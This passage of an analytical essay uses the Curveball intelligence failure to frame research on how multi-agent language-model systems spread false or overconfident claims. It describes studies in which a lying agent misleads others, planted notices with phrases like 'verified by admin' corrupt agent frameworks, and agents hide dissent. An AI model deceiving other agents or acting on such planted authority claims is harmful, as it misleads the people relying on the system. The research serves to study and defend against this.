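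One of its witnesses was the council's officer for the Near East and South Asia, presumably Pillar, though it did not name him. He described a "zeitgeist" in which everyone was focused on Iraq's weapons and war seemed inevitable. But he also said he did not see how analysts with the intelligence they had could have reached a different conclusion. Pillar said much the same in 2006. He thought that without the politics, the agencies would probably have reached similar basic judgments on weapons, but would have worded and qualified them differently.

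Kerr and colleagues came to a similar view. On al-Qaida, policymakers wanted an answer that the analysts did not believe, and the analysts refused to give it. On weapons, the two sides already agreed, so any pressure may have reinforced what the analysts thought. The analysts might have examined their assumptions more closely if policymakers had been less interested, but Kerr and colleagues thought they were unlikely to have changed their minds.

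The analysts resisted pressure on the question of Iraq's ties to al-Qaida, where it was heaviest, which is probably the best evidence that intimidation alone doesn't explain the weapons estimate. It is weaker evidence against a subtler effect on that estimate, because people who notice pressure to change their opinion may not notice pressure to keep it.

### The shift that began in 2000

The Bush administration cannot have caused Defense HUMINT's failure to vet Curveball or WINPAC's early decision that his story was plausible. The agencies began raising their assessment of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, when Bill Clinton was president, and Bush did not take office until January 2001.

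WINPAC's firmer statement that Iraq "continues to produce" biological agents also came fairly early, in October 2001, about ten months before the speeches of August and September 2002 that the Democratic senators cited most heavily. But it came only a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Rumsfeld had raised the idea of striking Iraq on the day of the attacks. Critics said the agencies had failed to "connect the dots" before the attacks, and the Senate committee thought this criticism had probably strengthened the agencies' tendency to see a threat in scattered evidence about Iraq.

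So political pressure from the Bush administration can't explain where the mistake came from. It could still help explain the last and most important changes in wording, when "suggests" became "we know" and the hedges disappeared from the estimate. Nobody outside the government can determine whether it did without the drafts that Tenet withheld.

Concern about politics is easier to see after the invasion, when WINPAC managers worried about how abandoning Curveball would look to policymakers. That worry was enough to cause a delay even without a request from an official.

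### Preparing for the worst

The approaching war also influenced the analysts in a way that did not depend on shared belief or on anyone demanding a particular answer. Some told the Commission that they had leaned towards the worst case in the estimate because American troops would soon have to face whatever weapons Iraq had. Soldiers might die if an analyst wrongly dismissed germ weapons, while a false report of them would leave soldiers carrying protective suits they did not need.

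That is a sensible way to advise a general who is deciding what equipment to pack, but it serves a senator badly when he is deciding whether there should be a war. He needs to know what is likely, and for him a false alarm could be the more serious error. The estimate went to Congress days before the vote to authorise force, with no explanation that the analysts had leaned towards the worst case. The CIA had been more open in its June 2002 paper on Iraq and al-Qaida, where it said it had been "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections.

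Worst-case thinking also made political pressure harder to investigate. An analyst who shaded his judgment to protect soldiers could honestly say that no politician had influenced him, even though he had shaded it because politicians were planning a war.

Why the estimate was wrong is also a separate question from why the war happened. Duck of Minerva, a blog by international relations scholars, criticises Jervis's emphasis on the agencies' mistakes and argues that the invasion cannot be blamed on an intelligence failure free of political pressure. That may be right, and the administration might have gone to war even with a far more cautious estimate, but it would still be worth knowing why the agencies believed Curveball.

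### What each explanation would change

If the main problem was that readers lost track of the sources, the agencies needed better source records. The National Intelligence Council later required the agencies that collect intelligence to review the reliability of any source an estimate uses. In 2002, that rule might have forced Defense HUMINT to admit that it had never checked Curveball. It would have made less difference to WINPAC's analysts, who already knew how much depended on him.

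Those analysts needed somebody to challenge their starting assumption. The Commission recommended groups "licensed to be troublesome" that would argue against the prevailing view. It warned that these groups must not simply argue for a harsher view, as an outside panel known as Team B had done when it reviewed estimates of Soviet power in the 1970s. It also thought such groups would not be enough, because analysts need to consider alternative explanations whenever new evidence arrives. If the analysts had asked what the site would look like were Curveball lying, one answer would have been that the wall was permanent.

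A challenger in 2002 probably could not have shown that Iraq had no biological weapons, since the evidence for that was thin too. But he could have shown how little evidence for the weapons remained without Curveball. That would have been a good reason to express less than "high confidence", which is roughly the correction Jervis's argument calls for.

If political pressure caused the error, the remedy would be to change the relationship between the agencies and the people they serve, and this is the hardest fix to design. The Commission quoted a former head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, who said that the country's intelligence chief has to be close to the president for his work to matter, but that being close can make him lose his objectivity. Keeping policymakers away from analysts would also prevent them from asking WINPAC questions that might expose a weak source, such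 as how many people had actually seen the trucks.

A more modest change would be to watch how people phrase their requests. People can influence an answer by how they ask, without threatening anyone, much as a user can sway a language model that defers to his stated view. In September 2002, Senator Dianne Feinstein requested an estimate of "the nature, magnitude and immediacy of the threat" from Iraq. Durbin and Bob Graham asked about the status of Iraq's weapons programmes, and Levin asked about their current state. In the Senate committee's summary of the letters, none of the four senators asked outright whether the programmes still existed. Three of them later voted against the war, so the assumption that the programmes existed was not confined to people who wanted a war.

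## Do AI agents lose a claim's source, and does attaching it help?

If the estimate went wrong because its readers lost track of where its claims came from, attaching a source record to each claim should have prevented much of the damage. Nobody can test this on the 2002 estimate itself, but researchers can send the same claim through the same chain of AI agents with and without a source record and compare the results.

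### Five agents and nothing to check with

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran this test with claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. They used only claims labelled "not enough info", which the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Each claim went through five agents in turn. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next one but received no new evidence to check the claim against. Similarly, Curveball's American readers could repackage his claims but could not question him.

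The agents ran on five small models that anyone can download. In some chains, one model handled all five stages. In a mixed chain, Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite models took one stage each, always in that order. Cao and Dou ran every claim three times to allow for chance variation.

Another model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, compared each output with the original claim in both directions. Suppose the original claim is that a film came out in 2002, and an agent writes that it came out in 2002 and won three awards. The new text implies the old one, but not the reverse, so the agent has expanded the claim. If each text implies the other, they are equivalent. If only the original implies the output, the agent has kept just part of the claim, and if neither implies the other, the agent has lost it. Outputs that conflict with the original claim are grouped separately.

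Cao and Dou also measured unsupported added detail. Their program splits an output into small statements and calculates the share supported by neither the original claim nor any supplied evidence. In the film example, one of the two statements is unsupported, so the share is 50%. Powell's figure of 18 trucks would probably count as an unsupported detail, because it seems to have come from multiplication and not from a witness.

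| After the fifth agent | One model, text only | One model, with record | Mixed chain, text only | Mixed chain, with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.7% | 97.0% | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Expanded | 14.7% | 0.5% | 28.9% | 0.7% |
| Only part kept | 3.9% | 0.04% | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.4% | 1.6% | 20.7% | 2.1% |
| Original lost | 7.4% | 1.0% | 12.3% | 1.4% |
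| Unsupported added detail | 31% | 2% | 59% | 3% |

Without a record, most of the loss in the single-model chains occurred at the first agent. Only 74.7% of outputs were equivalent to the original after that step, and the next four agents lowered the figure by another 12 points. The mixed chain started at 93.5% and was still at 79.3% after the third agent, then fell to 41.6% at the Mistral stage.

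In the other condition, each agent received the claim with its support status, source, evidence and handover history, and had to return all of these in a fixed format. This nearly eliminated the changes. On its face, that result strongly supports the lost-sourcing explanation, at least for agents like these.

Part of the effect may come from the format, though. An agent filling in a form with a separate field for the claim may just copy the claim across. Cao and Dou did not test the same form without the source details, and they leave the contribution of each component to future work.

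The agents also damaged some of the records. In the single-model chains, 91.5% of fifth-stage outputs returned the record complete. In the mixed chain, Mistral returned it complete only 64.6% of the time, while Granite, the next model, did so 99.9% of the time. Granite's figure does not show that records survived the whole chain, because Cao and Dou checked each agent only against the information it had received at that stage. The order of the models never changed, so the experiment cannot show whether Mistral was worse at passing on records or just had a difficult place in the chain. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable than any of these five and might lose much less.

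### Cleaner text, slightly less accurate

More handovers do not always make a text worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers before writing its own. The study split the answers into separate claims and used reference facts and a judging model to score how poorly the claims were supported. In three-agent chains, this hallucination score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, where zero is best. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769.

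They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The agents corrected 35% and softened 19%, while 21% survived as errors, 7% got worse and 11% disappeared. In 4% of cases, an agent spoiled or removed something true. Deleting a claim improves a hallucination score because a missing claim can't be wrong, but it may also remove something the reader needed. Accuracy fell by only two points, but the better hallucination score still didn't mean the text was more accurate.

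Part of the improvement probably came from the choice of models. The published averages for each model match those for each position, which implies that in the main experiment GPT-5.3 always wrote the first answer and Llama 3 70B always wrote the third. When Jamshidi and colleagues changed the order, chains ending with Llama scored 0.263 and 0.271, and chains ending with GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338. A single agent scored about 0.42, so review seems to have helped in every order.

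These agents had an advantage over Cao and Dou's because they could see the original question and already knew a good deal about photosynthesis. An official reading about germ trucks was closer to the position of an agent that receives only its predecessor's summary of an obscure claim and has nothing to correct it with.

### Missing hedges

The content of Curveball's claim changed fairly little between 2000 and 2003, but the agencies' stated confidence in it rose greatly, from "suggests" to "we know". Cao and Dou did not measure changes in stated confidence separately, but other researchers have.

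Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, or to rewrite them for ordinary readers. Another model judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. In one example, a radiologist wrote that a lung disease might explain an abnormality on an X-ray, and the model's paraphrase attributed the abnormality to the disease.

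Rewriting changed the certainty of 12.5% to 75% of the sentences, depending on the model and the task. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. The problem was worst for tentative statements, and four of the five models made at least half of the most cautious scientific sentences sound more certain. Nearly all the change in the scientific sentences came with the first rewrite, but in the radiology sentences it built up over repeated rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five.

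The pattern has exceptions. When GPT-5.4 rewrote scientific findings as news, it lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it. Larger models did better on only some tasks. The problem was also smaller in summaries of whole abstracts, which changed 15–25% of the claims, but there the models raised certainty at least three times as often as they lowered it. Certainty is also hard to measure, because people agree only weakly about which of two sentences sounds more certain. However, the judging model matched the average human opinion better than a typical individual did.

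Telling the models to preserve certainty helped only partly. With that instruction and two others, the share of scientific paraphrases that changed the original's certainty fell from 51% to 40%. The models now raised and lowered certainty about equally often, so the errors mostly cancelled out in the average.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found a related fault in an earlier study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They examined 4,900 summaries by ten models released between 2023 and early 2025, and counted changes such as turning "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". The models' summaries of medical articles were nearly five times as likely as experts' summaries to contain such broad conclusions. Asking the models for accuracy did not help, and seems to have made the problem slightly worse. The Claude models'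 summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

The two studies found different effects from one possible remedy, setting the models' randomness to zero. Peters and Chin-Yee found that it led to far fewer broad conclusions, whereas Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more common. Both may be right, since they measured different things with different models, but a designer can't assume that reducing randomness will make summaries more accurate.

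Two other papers offer weaker evidence. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that words such as "may" and "suggest" appeared 22.8% less often in machine-learning abstracts after language models became widely used, while assertive words held steady. Nobody knows how many of those abstracts a model helped write. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening video transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges but mostly kept formal ones.

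Some doubts are never written down. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent may choose one search query over another by a narrow margin, but the next agent sees only the query and can't tell a near tie from a confident choice. In small experiments, models that received a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty were less overconfident. Shi and colleagues suggest passing on part of the agent's internal state, which they found carried more of the doubt than a written explanation did. However, people can't read such a state, which is a serious drawback if they have to audit the chain. For Curveball, one plain sentence saying that no American had questioned him would have conveyed most of the doubt.

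### The rules the agencies adopted

The US agencies chose a remedy much like a source record. Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence in December 2004, and the director issued two sets of rules in 2007. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the reports they used and describe whatever affects a source's credibility, such as his access, his motives and whether anyone has validated him. Directive 203 requires them to explain how uncertain a judgment is and why, separate what the sources reported from what the analysts assumed or concluded, and consider alternatives. A 2015 revision also tied some words to numbers, so that "likely" means a 55–80% chance.

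Under these rules, the drafters of the estimate would have had to support "multiple sensitive sources" with citations, and a careful reader could have seen how many led back to one man. The drafters would also have had to explain who had judged Curveball credible and why.

The rules still depend on the accuracy of what people enter. Defense HUMINT mistook the analysts' enthusiasm for validation, so one of its officers could have written in good faith that Curveball was a validated source. Describing a source well once is also not enough. The agencies' December 2000 paper for the National Security Council had roughly the caveats that Directive 206 requires, but WINPAC's paper ten months later was firmer. Every later paper has to keep the caveats, just as every agent had to keep Cao and Dou's records.

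If each paper cites the reports it uses, an agency that withdraws a report can also find every paper that cited it and warn the readers. Defense HUMINT could not rely on such a link in 2002, when it issued its notice about the Iraqi major without attaching the notice to his report.

There is little public evidence on whether these reforms made estimates more accurate. The agencies grade samples of their own work against the standards, but most of the results are secret. Even good grades would mainly show that analysts followed the rules. Accuracy is much harder to measure because many judgments never get a test as clear as the search of Iraq. Other things also changed at the same time, so it would be hard to tell whether the reforms caused any improvement.

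### Knowing the source and using it

WINPAC's analysts knew that most of the reports came from Curveball and still gave them too much weight. Models can make a similar mistake. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical trials, which often produce several papers each. In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. The model had a paper from one trial and then received either a second paper from the same trial or a paper from a different one.

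When researchers asked GPT-5.5 directly which of two papers came from an independent study, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they asked it in a separate session to weigh the evidence, it counted a second paper from the same trial as independent support five times out of five for each of the three claims in the original set. In two later cases it made the error four times out of five, but never after the researchers had labelled the papers by trial and told it to group them that way. Five medical claims are a small sample, but the result suggests that a source record works better with an instruction on how to use it.

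Models can also respond wrongly to an instruction. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) showed models news reports about invented people, so the models had almost no other information to rely on. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the false claims after one report and 71% after three identical reprints from different outlets. A note explaining that the reprints were one source did not significantly change how often it accepted the claims.

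Gemini 2.5 Pro responded to the note, but it did not count sources. It had accepted 64% of the false claims from a single report, so its rate should have stayed near 64% with three reprints and the note, but it accepted none of them and rejected the true claims as well. It seems to have treated "one source" as a warning that the story was false. An official might react the same way to an honest note on a good informant, which gives the people writing such notes a reason to leave them out.

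Metales and colleagues had more success when they removed the copies before the model saw them. In a simulated stream of news, this reduced the share of copied lies that four models accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of truths they accepted by at most about 4 points. The method depends on recognising copies. Their detector linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, so if a liar sends out ten, the chance that at least one goes undetected and looks like a second source is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The detector caught no copies that a language model had reworded. A second detector, which compared names and figures, caught most of those, but only 17% of the real cases in which two outlets had written their own versions of the same source's material. A record made when the information is collected avoids this guesswork, provided that whoever makes it is honest.

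Counting each source once is only an approximation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested models on puzzles in which two sources each made three reports, every report was right 65% of the time, and the correct probability could be calculated exactly. The models were told to count only the first report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this rule in all 744 puzzles where reports from the same source made their errors independently, and their answers moved further from the correct ones because the rule excluded real information in the second and third reports. When the later reports merely repeated the source, the rule gave the right answer.

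Shao and colleagues cite a formula for the cases in between. If *k* reports have errors that follow a normal distribution, are equally large on average and have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth as much as this many independent reports:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If the errors in 100 reports from one man have a correlation of 0.9, the reports are equivalent to 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.9), or about 1.1, independent ones. At a correlation of 0.2, they are equivalent to nearly five. These correlations are invented, but a fabricator's reports must be near the top of the range, because if he made up the trucks, every report about them is wrong for the same reason. A reader therefore needs to know how many people supplied the reports and what could make them all wrong together.

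### An accurate record of a lie

Even a perfect record of a claim's source doesn't stop a lie from being passed on. In Cao and Dou's best results, an unsupported claim reached the end of the chain unchanged, which was how their experiment defined success. They say that their method neither verifies claims nor stops them. With a perfect record, the president would have learned that the claim about mobile plants rested mainly on one unvetted man, but the claim would still have been false.

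A record of a claim's source can even make a false claim more persuasive. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), naming a source changes how much weight models give to evidence, even when nothing shows that the evidence came from that source. People do this too. The note about the Iraqi major's lie-detector test made his story look better than it was.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that checks claims against their sources. Each claim has to point to a place in a source. A separate program opens the source, compares it with the claim, and rejects any claim whose source it cannot retrieve. This would catch an agent that invented a citation or strengthened the wording. In Curveball's case, though, the program would have opened one of his reports, found that he did describe seven plants, and accepted the claim. Someone would still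 have had to find out whether he was telling the truth, which comparing texts cannot settle.

Even so, a record helps the reader in two ways. First, it lets them count sources. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an agent may store an early mistake in its memory and later retrieve it as if it were new support. With a record, the next agent could see that the supposed confirmation is the original claim repeated. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) recommends also recording which connections between facts an agent added itself. If Leitenberg is right, such a note could have shown that the drawings of the trucks came largely from the CIA's own idea of them.

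The second is to withdraw conclusions when a source is discredited. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, gives an example in which an auditor can see that a final answer may have relied on a stored item that later evidence contradicted. When the CIA recalled Curveball's reports in May 2004, such a record would have shown that the judgments on mobile plants and on drying biological agents relied on them. It might well have missed the judgment on chemical weapons, because the chemical weapons specialists had become more confident after seeing their colleagues' conclusion and may never have cited Curveball.

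## Do other agents correct a false report or spread it?

A source record shows where a claim came from, but somebody still has to question the claim. Many agencies reviewed the Iraq estimate partly for that purpose, yet none seriously disputed its section on biological weapons. Designers of agent hierarchies rely on similar review when they have agents discuss a question, vote on it or check one another's work.

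### One liar among five agents

Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, tested this with 120 short stories about an object that people move from place to place. Five agents each played one character and saw only part of what happened. None of them could work out alone where the object ended up, but two or three honest agents could by combining what they saw. They answered privately, read one another's testimony, and then discussed the question for three rounds. They could answer "unknown" at any point. Each story ran twice, once with five honest agents and once with a liar who had seen the object's last move and tried to lead the others to an earlier location.

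In one of the stories, a turnip starts in a green pantry. Amelia moves it to a blue box, Hannah moves it to a green bottle, and Lucas puts it back in the pantry, where it stays. Hannah sees Lucas move it, but Mason sees only Hannah's move. When Hannah is the liar, she describes Lucas's move truthfully and then falsely adds that the turnip went back to the green bottle. Mason honestly reports that he last saw it there. His report appears to support Hannah's, but it doesn't, because he missed Lucas's move. Similarly, the satellite pictures of Curveball's sites fitted his story but didn't show that Iraq had made any germs there.

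The table shows the final votes in 360 runs of each kind, excluding the agent that played the liar's character. A majority means at least three of the other four agents.

| Final result | All honest | One liar |
|---|---|---|
| Majority for the true location | 72.5% | 14.2% |
| Majority for the liar's location | 4.4% | 43.3% |
| No majority, or a majority for "unknown" | 22.5% | 42.2% |
| Majority for some other location | 0.6% | 0.3% |

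The fall in correct majorities overstates how badly the agents reasoned, because nobody could disprove Hannah's lie from the testimony. Lucas knew that he had put the turnip in the pantry, but not that it had stayed there. Yan and colleagues built the stories so that once someone lied, either the liar or the honest witness could be the unreliable one. An agent that answered "unknown" was therefore reasoning well, though it could not add to the correct majorities. The rise in wrong majorities measures the harm better. When the agents settled on one of the two locations, they chose the liar's three times as often as the true one.

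About 85% of the final gap in correct majorities between the honest and deceived groups was present after the agents had read the testimony, before they began their discussion. Discussion mostly pushed each group further in the direction it was already going. It raised correct majorities in the honest groups by about 11 percentage points and wrong majorities in the deceived groups by about 16.

The honest agents cited the two witnesses' accounts about equally often, but over the discussion the share of their statements that endorsed the liar's account rose to 70.7%, while the share that endorsed the honest witness's account fell to 25.4%. Groups running on Grok-4.5 did best when every agent was honest and worst when one lied, so being good at combining evidence did not protect them.

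In another test with GPT-5.5, the liar testified and then left before the discussion. The remaining agents reached a correct majority in 37 of the 120 stories, compared with 93 when the same agent left without testifying. In the last round, 273 statements from honest agents still cited the lie, and 197 of those endorsed it. Similarly, Curveball's last report was over a year old by the time of the estimate, and WINPAC's analysts defended his claims without further help from him.

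Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had seen nothing themselves. When the observers only read the finished discussion, a majority of them chose the liar's location in 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. They were no better at finding the true location, which a majority chose in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants. When the observers joined the discussion, wrong majorities across the whole group fell by 90%, but correct ones fell too. The observers cited both accounts and rarely endorsed either, which was sensible because the evidence left the question open. The outside panel that the estimate's drafters skipped might have had a similar effect. It probably couldn't have determined whether the trucks existed, but it could have said that nobody had shown they did.

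Yan and colleagues got these results with reasoning effort set to low for GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.5 and reasoning switched off for DeepSeek-v4-pro. More reasoning would not necessarily have made the agents more careful about what the testimony proved. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that groups gained more from discussion with reasoning switched off, because reasoning agents more readily adopted the majority's answer.

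### When nobody means to deceive

Curveball lied, but the officers who passed on his reports mostly seem to have believed them. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) studied groups of honest agents, some of which had read something false. Three agents debated trivia questions, commonsense puzzles and moral judgments. One, two or all three received a passage supporting a wrong answer, with no warning that it might be unreliable.

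This study is useful because it compares debate with a plain vote, in which three copies of the same model answered separately and the majority answer won. The same number of copies had read the false passage as in the debate. Without such a comparison, a debate with one misinformed agent can look robust just because the other two outvote it.

With one misinformed agent, debate was never significantly more accurate than the plain vote. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points less accurate for all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded agents that would otherwise have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than the vote for two of the models, while Llama 3.3 improved only on some tasks. A debate among three misinformed agents was still 16 to 45 points less accurate than a single agent that had read nothing false.

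The false answer spread partly because the misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often, not because it was unusually persuasive. Agents were no more likely to switch after disagreeing with it than after disagreeing with any other agent. The speaking order also contributed. Other agents adopted the false answer in 24–62% of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last, but in at most 17% when it spoke first. In the Curveball case, the WINPAC analyst was in a position similar to speaking last after the December 2002 meeting, since she alone seems to have proofread the summary.

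A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage, and did not significantly lower it when the passage was true. This is more encouraging than the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which rejected true claims along with false ones after a note about their source. When only one agent was misinformed, the warning helped in some cases and made little difference in others.

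Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy, and in two cases lowered it by 7 or 8 points. This agent spoke after the others had given their answers. The specialist who had met Curveball also raised his doubts late, in an e-mail the day before Powell's speech.

Becker and colleagues used only passages that two other models judged to clearly support the wrong answer. On the puzzles and moral questions, these passages did three to seven times as much damage to a single agent as the excluded ones, so an ordinary misleading document would probably do less harm.

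### Why the two studies differ

In Yan and colleagues' test, a liar who testified and left did nearly as much harm as one who stayed to argue. An honest agent with a faulty memory could have given the same testimony, so the presence of a liar may not be the important difference.

The other agents' prior knowledge probably matters more. In Becker and colleagues' debates, agents could often answer from general knowledge. On the commonsense puzzles, groups of five with no false passage were right 75–87% of the time. An agent that had read the false passage still had that knowledge, and another agent's objection could prompt it to use it. In the turnip stories, over 75% of the private answers before the testimony were "unknown", so those agents had almost no knowledge of their own with which to challenge a confident witness. This explanation is an inference, because the studies also used different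 models, tasks and group sizes, and neither varied the agents' knowledge on its own.

A third study, *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also found that agents spread false claims. In the study, one agent promoted 540 false claims about made-up things to five honest agents. The agents could remember earlier rounds and search a small simulated web, where every article about the made-up things came from the promoter or an agent it had convinced. When asked alone, GPT-5.5 accepted 2.6% of the claims and Claude Opus 5 accepted 0.6%. After ten rounds in a group, honest GPT-5.5 agents accepted about 50% and honest Claude Opus 5 agents about 40%.

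The officials who reviewed the estimate were more like the agents in the turnip stories. Many of them knew a great deal about Iraq and biological weapons, but everything they knew about the trucks came from the same few reports.

In two small models that Yu and colleagues tested, acceptance of the claims changed by less than one point after the promoter left. In a separate comparison, they tried correcting the claims. Acceptance was 84.4% with no correction, 57.1% after refutations appeared on the simulated web, and 27.8% after every honest agent received a correction directly. The fabrication notice about the Iraqi major was more like the web refutations, because Defense HUMINT had not attached it to his report.

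### What counts as a false consensus

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes a passing mistake from a settled one by tracking a single false claim through a group. An agent has adopted the claim if it states the claim as true or reaches a conclusion that would not hold without it. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it has not adopted it. The group has reached a false consensus when the average chance that an agent has adopted the claim rises above a chosen threshold and stays there for a set number of rounds. With a threshold of 80% and three rounds, for example, ten agents would have reached a false consensus if nine of them adopted the claim for three rounds in a row.

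Under this definition, an agent can be part of a false consensus without ever repeating the claim. The chemical weapons specialists are close to an example, because much of their confidence depended on the trucks Curveball described, even though they worked on a different subject. The definition is less useful to a group while it is making the mistake, because applying it requires knowing that the claim is false.

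Xie and colleagues also derive a condition for a false claim to spread from a small start. Let β be the chance that one agent's use of the claim leads a reader to adopt it, and δ the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. Let ρ measure how densely the agents read one another. The number of agents relying on the claim then changes in each early round by a factor of roughly

(1 − δ) + βρ

so the claim spreads if βρ is larger than δ. In a group of five agents who all read one another, ρ is 4. If β is 10% and δ is 30%, the factor is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 and the claim gains ground. If the agents become more critical and δ rises to 50%, the factor is 0.9 and the claim dies out. A sixth agent who reads everything but checks no more than the others raises ρ to 5 and the first factor to 1.2. These figures are invented, but they show how an extra reviewer can make things worse.

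Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions. They tested six common frameworks for building groups of agents. In five of them, every agent came to rely on the notice, including in groups with a reviewer or a quality-control role. This was a hard test, since agents are supposed to trust their instructions.

A false claim in an ordinary message corrupted the final result much less often, unless it came with a claim of authority. In LangChain, one of the six frameworks, the bare claim did so in 0–3% of runs, depending on the task. Adding phrases such as "verified by admin" raised the rate to 85–97%. *Where Reliability Lives* (2026) reports a related result, that whether agents acted on identical false testimony depended on how far they had been set to trust the source. The words "deemed credible" may likewise have made people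 more willing to accept Curveball's claims.

### Facts that only one agent holds

A group can also go wrong without any false claim, if nobody mentions the fact that would change its mind. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested this with a design from social psychology called a hidden profile. Every member of the group knows some facts that favour a wrong answer, and each also has a fact that the others don't. The right answer becomes clear only when they pool what they know.

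In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to one town with well-supplied hotels, that a tunnel leads to another with shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. The hill looks like the worst choice. But one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. The third knows that a supply truck was heading into the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out both towns, leaving the hill, which people can still reach by car.

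Across 65 such tasks and 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents could use the facts once they had them. When every agent had to disclose everything at the start, GPT-4.1's accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6%. A milder procedure, in which each agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong, raised accuracy to 80%.

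People have the same difficulty. A review cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that human groups spent much more time on facts that everyone had than on facts held by one member. On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues found that people chose correctly 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% of the time when given all the facts. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.3% and 73.3%. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at requesting information from other agents.

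The Curveball case had the same gap in the autumn of 2002, when Drumheller and the analysts at other agencies each knew something the other did not.

Adding reviewers does not necessarily close such a gap. Discussion raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by 35 points in groups of three agents but by less than one point in groups of seven, though the larger groups were tested on only a handful of tasks. Telling one of four agents to argue against the rest raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. The Commission's proposed groups "licensed to be troublesome" might need similar care, since a challenger can disrupt a discussion that was going well.

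An agent may also disagree and keep quiet about it. Mansuri and colleagues asked agents for their answers publicly and then in a separate private query, and counted how often an agent that had disagreed with the majority went along with it in public. In their model, a group can overturn a wrong majority only if this rate stays below a critical value:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

Here γ is how strongly open disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, and a is how often an agent that goes along with the group in public also changes its private answer. If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents hide their disagreement less than about 55% of the time. If γ is 0.2 and a stays the same, the limit falls to about 29%.

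Discussion generally helped less as agents hid more disagreement, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. Telling agents to answer honestly made them speak up more. A private answer may not be what a model "really" believes, but the gap between that answer and what it tells the group is still informative. The Energy Department analyst described similar behavior, saying the department did not want to contradict the nuclear judgment shortly before a war.

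### When everyone agrees

The lack of dissent on biological weapons in the estimate is weaker evidence if the agencies could all be wrong for the same reason. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, model this with nine agents voting yes or no. In 90% of cases, each agent independently has a 20% chance of being wrong. In the other 10%, all the agents share the same bad evidence, and each has a 90% chance of being wrong.

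In an ordinary case, all nine agree on the right answer with probability 0.8⁹, or about 13.4%. With bad evidence, all nine agree on the wrong answer with probability 0.9⁹, or about 38.7%. If we weight these probabilities by how often each kind of case occurs, 12.1% of all votes are unanimous and right, and 3.9% are unanimous and wrong. A unanimous vote is therefore wrong about 24% of the time, compared with about 12% for majority votes in general.

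Someone who can make only a few checks should then start with the unanimous votes, though this depends on how misleading the shared evidence is. If each agent has an 80% chance of being wrong in the bad cases, unanimous votes are slightly safer than average and it is better to check close votes. The CIA's task force on Iraqi weapons treated the biological question, the equivalent of a unanimous vote, as largely settled and concentrated on the other questions.

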